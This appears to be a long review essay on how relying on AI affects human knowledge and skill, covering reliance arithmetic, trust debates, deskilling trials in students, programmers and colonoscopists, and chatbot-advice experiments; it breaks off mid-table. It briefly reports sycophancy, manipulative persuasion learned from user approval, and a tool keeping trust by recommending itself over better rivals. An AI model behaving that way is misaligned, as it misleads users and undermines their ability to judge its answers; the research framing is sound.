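# When relying on AI for knowledge and reasoning does harm, and how AI can help people find the truth

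## What it means to rely on AI for knowledge

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. Through chatbots such as ChatGPT, people now commonly ask them about symptoms, tax rules and the news, or have them judge an argument or suggest an idea. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, write that these systems now rival search engines for questions that call for comprehension and synthesis. They also cite an estimate that AI generates all or part of about 9% of the articles US news outlets publish. Philosophers call matters of knowledge and belief *epistemic*, and the epistemic question about AI is whether using it makes people's beliefs truer and their reasoning sounder, or less so.

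People relied on others for knowledge long before AI. Nobody has time to master every subject, so people take the word of doctors, journalists and textbooks for most of what they believe. This works fairly well because the sources are mostly right and because people can often tell when one is wrong. AI can change both how reliable people's sources are and how easily people can spot errors.

### Terms

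*Reliance* means basing what one believes or does, wholly or partly, on an AI system's output. A cook who asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken and sets the timer by its answer relies on it. Reliance is behaviour, while trust is an attitude, and a person can have either without the other. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may have a low opinion of a system and still have to use it.

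*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong AI output when one's own judgement or a feasible check would have done better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Searching for any one of the cases would have exposed the problem. Many studies use the word more loosely, for every wrong output that a person accepts, including errors the person would have made anyway and had no means of catching. *Underreliance* is rejecting a correct output that would have improved one's answer, as when a tenant dismisses a chatbot's correct statement of the notice period and pays an extra month's rent. Much overreliance comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it, as when a driver follows a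 navigation app past a "road closed" sign.

*Cognitive offloading* means handing part of a mental task to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning, as when diners decide who should pay for the wine and have a chatbot divide the bill. *Cognitive surrender*, a term from recent experiments with reasoning puzzles, means adopting an AI answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny, as when someone asks a chatbot which of two phone contracts is cheaper and signs without looking at the prices. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly distinguishes "assisted" offloading, where the user works through reasons and comparisons that the AI supplies, from "automated" offloading, where the user takes less part in forming the belief.

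*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a tool does the work. Calculators made many people slower at mental arithmetic, but Ibrahim and colleagues regard this as fairly harmless because the skill is narrow and calculators are almost never wrong. They worry more about reasoning, writing and judgement, because people need those abilities to evaluate an AI's answers. Researchers usually test for deskilling by measuring *unassisted performance*, which is how well people do a task without AI, mostly after they have worked with it for a while. For example, a closed-book exam can measure a student's unassisted performance after a term of doing homework with a chatbot.

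*Discernment* is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A reader who disbelieves every headline has no discernment, even though they never fall for a false one. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate, for instance by praising a business plan that cannot make money. *Homogenisation* is the narrowing of the range of ideas, styles or beliefs across many people. A mild case would be wedding speeches that sound alike because they were all written by the same chatbot. *Epistemic defence* is the use of AI to protect or improve people's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. One example is a browser tool that uses AI to trace a viral quotation back to its source.

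### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose a person answers a set of questions, sees the AI's answer to each, and may then change her own. Whether relying on the AI makes her more accurate depends on the questions where they disagree and one of them is right. Where they already agree, she keeps her answer, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from such cases.

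Let *h* be her own accuracy and *a* the accuracy of the AI. Let *s* be the share of her errors that she corrects when the AI gives her the right answer, and *w* the share of her right answers that she abandons when the AI gives her a wrong one. If the two err independently, she is wrong and the AI right on a fraction *a*(1 − *h*) of the questions, and she is right and the AI wrong on a fraction (1 − *a*)*h*. So:

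change in accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*)*s* − (1 − *a*)*hw*

The table compares a person who is right 70% of the time with an expert who is right 90% of the time. Both accept 80% of the corrections they need (*s* = 0.8) and give up half of their right answers when given wrong advice (*w* = 0.5).

| Own accuracy | AI accuracy | Errors corrected (points) | Right answers lost (points) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
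| 70% | 90% | 21.6 | 3.5 | +18.1 |
| 70% | 50% | 12.0 | 17.5 | −5.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 4.5 | +2.7 |
| 90% | 80% | 6.4 | 9.0 | −2.6 |

Setting the change to zero gives the AI's break-even accuracy, *hw* / (*hw* + (1 − *h*)*s*). This is about 59% for the first person and about 85% for the expert, so a chatbot whose accuracy falls between the two can help a beginner and harm an expert. Checking the AI's answers matters as much as the quality of the AI. If the first person gave up a fifth of her right answers when the AI was wrong, instead of half, her break-even point would fall to about 37%.

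In the first row of the table, her accuracy rises to 88.1%, which is still below the 90% she would have scored by copying every answer. This is a common result. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. To beat both, a person has to raise *s* without raising *w*, and many aids raise them together. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants saw both assessments and the combined verdict. When the two assessments matched, these participants followed the verdict more often, although the AI was by design right 75% of the time whether the assessments matched or not. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict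 did not change decisions. By the formula, raising *s* and *w* by the same amount changes accuracy by that amount times (*a* − *h*), so extra compliance helps only where the AI is more accurate than the person to begin with.

Researchers can measure *s* and *w* directly by recording a person's answer, showing the advice and recording the answer again. Of the 22 papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 use this procedure. The review calls *s* "relative AI reliance" and 1 − *w* "relative self-reliance". Outside the laboratory, people seldom write down their own answer before asking an AI, and the participants in 20 of the papers were novices, so values from these experiments may not apply to a doctor or an accountant at work.

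The formula also leaves things out, beginning with shared errors. It assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, a common modelling assumption that *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) defends for easy cases, where human mistakes are mostly scattered slips. The assumption is weaker on hard questions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were correlated in forecasting tasks, quite strongly on the benchmark ForecastBench, and that prompting the models to reason differently did not reliably reduce the correlation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the overlap as the covariance of the two sets of errors, *c*, which is how much more often both are wrong than chance would predict. Including *c* in the formula lowers the change in accuracy by *c*(*s* −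 *w*). If the person and the 90%-accurate AI in the first row are both wrong on 8% of questions instead of the 3% that independence implies, her gain falls from 18.1 to 16.6 points. This loss is small, and she should worry more that the AI's agreement on those questions looks like confirmation.

The formula also leaves out lost practice, because it treats *h* as fixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) offers evidence from randomised trials that using AI can lower it. If lack of practice brings her own accuracy down from 70% to 60%, she still scores 85.8% with the 90% AI at hand. That is barely two points less than before, so she has little reason to notice the ten-point drop in her own accuracy. The human-like manner of chatbots may also contribute, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it has not yet been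 shown to cause people to keep handing their thinking to AI.

The formula covers only the user. When a thousand people make separate mistakes, they can correct one another, and the majority is often right where individuals are wrong. They lose that protection when they all take the same wrong answer from the same model, even if each of them has become more accurate on average. The formula also counts all errors equally, whether they spoil a dinner or lead to a wrong diagnosis.

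### Trust and track records

This arithmetic leaves out trust, which Pritchard (2026) thinks matters a good deal. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, he argues that generative AI, which produces text or images on request, does not meet the conditions for a trustworthy source of information, even though it is right most of the time.

Pritchard argues that trusting a person takes more than relying on them. Someone can rely on a careless tax adviser without trusting him, because his boss audits the work. To deserve trust, an informant must at least present what she believes to be true. Pritchard borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, even though everything she taught them was accurate. In Pritchard's view, a language model mimics human reasoning without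 understanding its own output, so it has no beliefs to present and, like a thermometer, cannot be trusted in this sense.

For trust in things like parachutes and cars, Pritchard's condition is *safety*, meaning that the good outcome could not easily have failed to occur. A high success rate does not guarantee safety. A parachute with a design flaw may open 99 times in 100 and still come close to failing on every jump, so nobody should trust it. Knowledge requires safety too. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she does not know it until she reads the result in a newspaper. Pritchard compares generative AI to the flawed parachute. It makes up facts and even sources, and usually withdraws them as soon as the user objects, which he takes as a sign that accuracy was never essential to its answers. A belief that rests only on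 an AI's output is therefore not knowledge, however often such beliefs turn out to be true.

Someone can accept the argument about belief and betrayal and still defend relying on AI. A thermometer isn't sincere, but a record of accurate readings is reason enough to use it. Marchal and colleagues take this view, following the philosophical position called reliabilism. They hold that a system that reliably tracks the truth can produce justified outputs whether or not it understands them. In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) add that the user must be in a position to notice when the tool stops working. They imagine a blind woman whose earpiece names the objects in front of her. She no longer thinks about the earpiece, but when it doesn't name a table she knows is in her kitchen, she realises that it has failed.

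This does not refute Pritchard, who applies the safety condition to reliance itself and so denies that a good record is enough. But he treats generative AI as a single source, and how easily a chatbot could be wrong depends heavily on the question. It could more easily misstate the wording of an obscure court ruling than the year the Second World War ended, and a record sorted by type of question can show the difference. The parachute example is also persuasive partly because a single failure is fatal. Pritchard is right, though, that users cannot tell from an average which answer is wrong. Naeem and Hauser concede much the same when they consider an earpiece that misses one table in a hundred, a fault its user would struggle to detect.

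In practice, the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute, which makes the outcome safe even if the main parachute is not, and Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they have independent support for its answers. The disagreement matters when people can't feasibly check those answers.

### Two outlooks

Checking depends on accurate sources and on people who still know how to use them, and AI could strengthen or weaken both. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) stresses the danger and describes three mechanisms of decline. AI can persuade and manipulate people, through deliberate misuse or unintended behaviour such as sycophancy. It invites a kind of cognitive offloading that earlier technologies did not, which risks cognitive decline. And feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each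 other's output, narrow the range of ideas available to both. In terms of the formula, misleading persuasion raises *w*, lost practice lowers *h*, and feedback loops make errors coincide. Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to amplify one another, which is plausible, since a person out of practice at reasoning should be easier to mislead. They describe the evidence as emerging, and they also think AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default.

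The essay "AI for epistemics", by the research organisation Forethought, discusses that possibility at much greater length. AI can think cheaply and can make knowledge available outside the specialist communities that now hold it. The essay describes possible software that would flag misleading content wherever a reader meets it, highlight loaded language, show a speaker's record of past claims or supply forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. It also describes floods of plausible but wrong text, dependence on AI for thinking, automated propaganda and surveillance used to punish dissent.

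Its main argument is that early differences compound. People with good tools for reasoning are better at recognising and choosing other good tools, and the text that models produce today becomes training data for later models. Societies have usually corrected themselves, partly because distorting the truth took many willing helpers and partly because people learned to spot new tricks. Forethought suspects that AI will do the helpers' work and that new tricks will appear faster than people can learn to spot them. The argument rests on reasoning about mechanisms and on historical precedents, with the Scientific Revolution as the hopeful example and cults as the grim one. Forethought says things could go either way.

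Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research ask what AI systems would have to be like to bring about the better outcome. They use the term "epistemic agents" for systems that pursue goals such as finding information without constant human input and that shape what people come to know. Such an agent might check a financial adviser's recommendations for conflicts of interest on a client's behalf, or it might weaken the client's own curiosity and judgement. They set three conditions for trusting an agent: it has demonstrated competence, it makes claims in a form that others can prove wrong, and it is truthful and open about the limits of its knowledge. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted material that people and machines could check claims against.

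It is easier to tell whether an AI deserves trust when the right answer eventually becomes known. Forethought's follow-up essay, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, treats forecasting as fairly tractable because forecasts can be checked against events, which lets a system build up a record. Conceptual research is much harder because people are poor judges of whether an explanation clarifies a matter or merely satisfies them, and a model that learns from their approval may learn to persuade. Forethought also warns of "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre tool that gains trust early may keep it by recommending itself over better rivals.

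## What people can do after the AI is taken away

People using an accurate AI can keep getting right answers while their own ability declines, so researchers have to take the AI away to detect the decline. They have now done this with adults solving fractions, school students, programmers and doctors. The worry is that learners who let a chatbot do their exercises may never acquire a skill, and that experts may lose skills they already have. So far, the evidence about learners is much stronger.

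### A quarter of an hour with a chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues report three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half, chosen at random, had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 beside the first twelve problems. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Pay did not depend on the answers and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

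The 17-point gap is hard to trust because the two groups lost very different shares of their members before the analysis. Liu and colleagues dropped everyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions. But almost anybody could pass that test with a chatbot supplying the answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept the kind of weak participants that the control group lost. If the AI group had also lost 26% of its members, and the extra people removed had all scored zero, its average would have been about 75% and the gap would have vanished. That is the worst case, but it means this experiment alone cannot settle the question.

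Liu and colleagues point out this problem and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. This time they screened participants on three easy problems that everyone did before the chatbot appeared, and they excluded similar shares of the AI group (11.7%) and the control group (12.9%). They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it when the AI group lost the chatbot, in case losing a sidebar is disruptive in itself. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the figures were 78% and 85%. Six or seven points is therefore a better estimate of the gap for fractions than the original 17. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

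Afterwards Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot, and the answers divided them sharply.

| Group | Share of AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Took hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the chatbot | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start, and their scores don't establish that taking answers does harm while taking hints does none. The groups had done about equally well on the easy problems, but three one-step sums can't measure small differences in ability. The people who ignored the chatbot beat the control group by twelve points, even though neither group had any help from AI. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true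 of people who ask for hints.

The last experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admission test, instead of fractions. The 201 participants answered five questions, either with the chatbot or without it, and then three more alone. The AI group got 76% of those three right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. Skipped questions count as wrong, but in all three experiments the extra skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in scores, because the AI groups also gave more wrong answers.

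Lack of practice explains part of this. The control group had worked through a dozen fraction problems while many in the AI group were copying answers, and one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared word for word in the practice set. For fractions, the experiments mainly show that people learn little from exercises that a chatbot does for them. Lack of practice explains the reading results less convincingly, because five questions can hardly teach an adult much. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just watched a chatbot finish a task in seconds find their own pace unbearably slow, and that people who never struggle through a problem don't learn what they can do. Either effect might wear off within the hour, but Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately. The participants also had nothing at stake.

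### Chatbots in schoolwork

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used "GPT Tutor", a version of the same chatbot that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

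KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, then scored 17% lower on a test without AI. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as the control group. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning. Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", and the tutor result supports this, because the harm largely disappeared when the chatbot stopped giving answers. This is better evidence for hints than the split among Liu's participants, since the students did not choose which chatbot they got. It does not show that withholding answers was enough by itself, because the tutor also had the teachers' input. It is also disappointing that the tutor improved practice so much without raising test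 scores above the control group's.

Students can also get around a tutor that withholds answers by opening another chatbot. Liu and colleagues therefore call such designs "band-aids" and want developers to train AI for people's long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction. Developers have shown little interest so far. In *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a keyword search of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 found ten on threats to users' cognition or mental health, and none on deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no economic incentive for companies to make products that encourage people to use them less.

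Without a trial, it is hard to find out how students use chatbots, partly because students do not reliably admit to using them. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) therefore examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform that teaches and tests mathematics and serves more than four million students a year. Some of its exercises are word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and finish in seconds. Others ask the student to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen, so there is no text to paste. The researchers compared the time students spent on each type before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

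A fall in study time alone could have many causes. Students might have become less patient after the pandemic, schools might have changed the syllabus, or the platform might have become easier to use. But such changes should affect graph problems about as much as word problems, whereas a chatbot should mainly affect word problems. Rismanchian and colleagues express the comparison in an equation for the average time on topic *j* in quarter *q*:

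log(time) = δ*ⱼ* + τ*_q* + β × *Wⱼ* × *t_q* + error

Here δ accounts for each topic's typical time, and τ accounts for changes that affect all topics in a given quarter. *W* is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and *t* is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. The coefficient β measures how much faster time on word problems falls than time on graph problems. For college students it is −0.0284, a fall of about 2.8% a quarter. Over eleven quarters this adds up to 27%, since *e* to the power of 11 × −0.0284 is about 0.73. The fall is 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5, when children are about ten. Time on graph problems stayed stable throughout. The age pattern also fits the explanation, because older students do more of their work unsupervised.

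Supervised tests suggest that students had not become quicker at solving word problems themselves, for example by learning from chatbots' explanations. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses, and some students take it in a testing centre while others take it at home. Relative to graph problems, the time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% in unsupervised tests but did not change in supervised tests. If students had become quicker themselves, it would have fallen in both.

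The placement test also measures what students know. One question in each thirty-question session appears regardless of how the student is doing, which avoids the bias from software choosing questions to suit the student. On these questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% over the eleven quarters in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. A student who would once have had a 70% chance of getting a word problem right would then have a chance of about 64% under supervision and about 81% at home.

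Any other explanation has to account for both changes. School closures in the pandemic, for example, may have left students worse at word problems, but they would not have made the same problems easier at home. Still, the finding about knowledge is much less certain than the finding about time. It rests on 6,698 supervised answers, in records that begin only in mid-2020, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2% to a fall of 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues never observe anyone using AI. Their records of study time and test results come from different sets of students, so they cannot check whether a student who pasted an answer later failed a similar question. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although it is not obvious that the company gains from evidence that students bypass its exercises. The fall in study time is large and specific enough that chatbots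 are by far the most likely cause, and the Turkish trial shows that using them in this way lowers test scores.

Adults learning on the job can run into the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, of the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task with a software library that was new to them. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. The engineers with the assistant then scored 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they let AI write code for them.

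A much-discussed study of essay writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is weaker evidence than any of these. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises its design. Over four months, 54 adults wrote essays in three twenty-minute sessions, with a language model, a search engine or no help. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). People who used the language model were worse at recalling quotations immediately afterwards. They also showed lower connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the brain rose and fell together less.

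Neither result is surprising in people who had left much of the writing to a machine, and low brain activity during an easy task is not damage. Evidence of what carries over has to come from the later session, when participants switched conditions, and only 18 people took part in it. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the study does not establish any permanent change in the brain.

### Doctors who search for growths

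Experts differ because they already have the skill. The best evidence about them comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The standard measure of this skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems now analyse the video during the examination and mark possible growths.

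While the AI is running, it usually helps. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* cites a pooled analysis of 21 randomised trials with over 18,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of colonoscopies with AI and 35.9% without. The benefit seems to depend on the doctor. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials and reports that AI raised detection by trainees and other less experienced doctors. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes a trial with 1,399 participants in which detection was already very good and AI made practically no difference (54.7% with AI, 53.9% without).

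In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

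The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics used the free capacity to examine people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined. Doctors with more patients may also have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

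Chance could also have exaggerated the fall, because people who have had an unusually good few months tend to do worse in the next few, with or without AI. The fall was largest, at 12.1 points, in the clinic that started with the highest rate. Similarly, the five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate started lower and went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

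Examinations done *with* AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, which is also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors who do the unassisted examinations in those trials may already have lost some skill through using AI. On this view, AI in the Polish clinics made up for only part of a loss that it had caused. But both second-period rates would also have been lower if doctors were busier or new patients had fewer adenomas. The study can't show which explanation is right, and in their reply to critics Budzyń and two co-authors describe it as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

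Two later studies found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both this study and the Polish one.

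| Doctors | Measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, once introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | At least one polyp ≥ 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | At least one polyp ≥ 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their rate looks higher after the AI was taken away than before it was introduced, but the difference nearly disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each examination, so they showed no measurable loss or gain in skill. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any point.

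These results conflict with the Polish ones less than it appears from the table. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues infer that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. The studies also used different measures. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so the growths that doctors missed were probably mostly small or harmless-looking, and a count that starts at 5 millimetres would exclude many of those. The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not raised these doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much.

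In Japan, Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. Over three years, ordinary experience could hide a loss of skill. The same problem affects the less experienced Norwegians, whose last phase came about a year and a half after the first. A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors with it, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But Okumura and colleagues matched the patients statistically instead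 of assigning them at random, so the difference may also have arisen because sicker patients were examined without AI.

If the Polish decline is real, it probably comes more from reduced attention than from forgetting. A doctor with decades of experience may well search less actively once she is used to a machine that points things out, but she does not forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when the AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer. Reduced attention resembles the loss of persistence in Liu's experiments more than the students' failure to learn, and it should be easier to reverse.

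Real forgetting seems to take longer. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for over a decade. When they lost the system, they could no longer do several of their routine tasks.

### Which skills are worth keeping

People have given up many skills without much regret, and a skill may not be worth practicing if a machine does it better and is almost always available. As a rough example from colonoscopy, assume that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off, as in Poland. Doctors would then find adenomas in more examinations overall as long as they used AI in at least 43% of them. A clinic that nearly always used AI could therefore do better for its patients despite the loss of skill.

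The calculation assumes that a doctor who is out of practice gains the full benefit of the AI. That may be wrong, because in the Polish figures, taken at face value, doctors found fewer adenomas with the AI than they had before it was introduced. If that were generally true, AI would do harm even in a clinic that never switched it off. Whether a skill can be allowed to lapse therefore depends both on whether the AI will stay available and on whether an unpractised person with the AI does better than a practised person did alone. Hospitals could find out by tracking detection with and without AI, starting before it is introduced.

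Some skills remain necessary for using an AI tool well. A detection system can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to expose every fold of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter on the Polish study, argues that doctors may sensibly spend less effort on watching each frame and more on exposing the whole surface and judging which growths matter. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and considers it dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The same reasoning applies to a programmer's ability to find errors and to anyone's ability to notice fake news stories or bad chatbot advice, because people who give up these abilities can't tell when to stop relying on the AI.

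Other skills matter because people need them to learn something else. Almost no adult has to multiply fractions by hand, but Liu and colleagues point out that a student who has not mastered fractions will struggle with algebra. So it matters when people start relying on AI. An engineer who learned to program before she had an AI assistant can judge what it produces and risks at most a gradual decline, but a beginner who has always had one may never reach her level. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study of accountants, told Lenharo that the next generation of programmers may have too little hands-on experience to understand the foundations of coding well, and that the same goes for accounting and law. In colonoscopy, none of the five trials with trainees and less experienced doctors established how well they work on their own after training with AI.

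The obvious way to preserve a skill worth keeping is to practise it without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" periods, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without the AI. The concern has a precedent in aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. But nobody has shown how much AI-off practice a doctor needs, or whether alternating between work with and without AI would help. The Polish doctors regularly worked days without AI, yet their detection rate on those days fell.

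## Wrong advice in reasoning puzzles and medical diagnosis

A skill protects people from an AI's mistakes only if they use it when they see the AI's answer. To test whether they do, researchers mix wrong answers in with right ones and count how many people accept the wrong ones. They have done this with puzzles that take a minute of arithmetic, and with mammograms, where a mistake in a real clinic could kill a patient.

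### Trick questions with a chatbot at hand

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes an explanation from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, which is that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. This is the best-known question in the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer that a quick check would expose.

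In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) asked each participant seven questions of this kind, reworded because many people know the originals. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, and registered their predictions and analyses in advance. In the first experiment, 359 people came to a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot shown beside each question, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short, confident justification either way.

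People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates the harm, because the planted mistake was the one people tend to make anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of that harm. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

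Correct advice raised their scores by 25 points, however. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it averaged about 51%, better than people without it. By the reliance formula, people would have done equally well with and without the chatbot if its accuracy had been only 36%. That threshold is low partly because the chatbot was designed to give the most common wrong answer, which does no harm to people who would have given it anyway. An AI with less predictable errors could do more harm, although people might also find those errors less tempting.

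In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. About half of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. It also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's right answers (92% against 88%). Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but don't eliminate it.

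The accuracy figures suggest a different interpretation. The last two columns of the table use the group averages to estimate the two shares in the formula, the share of errors corrected and the share of right answers lost.

| Group | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 46% | 31% |
| Online, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 45% | 28% |
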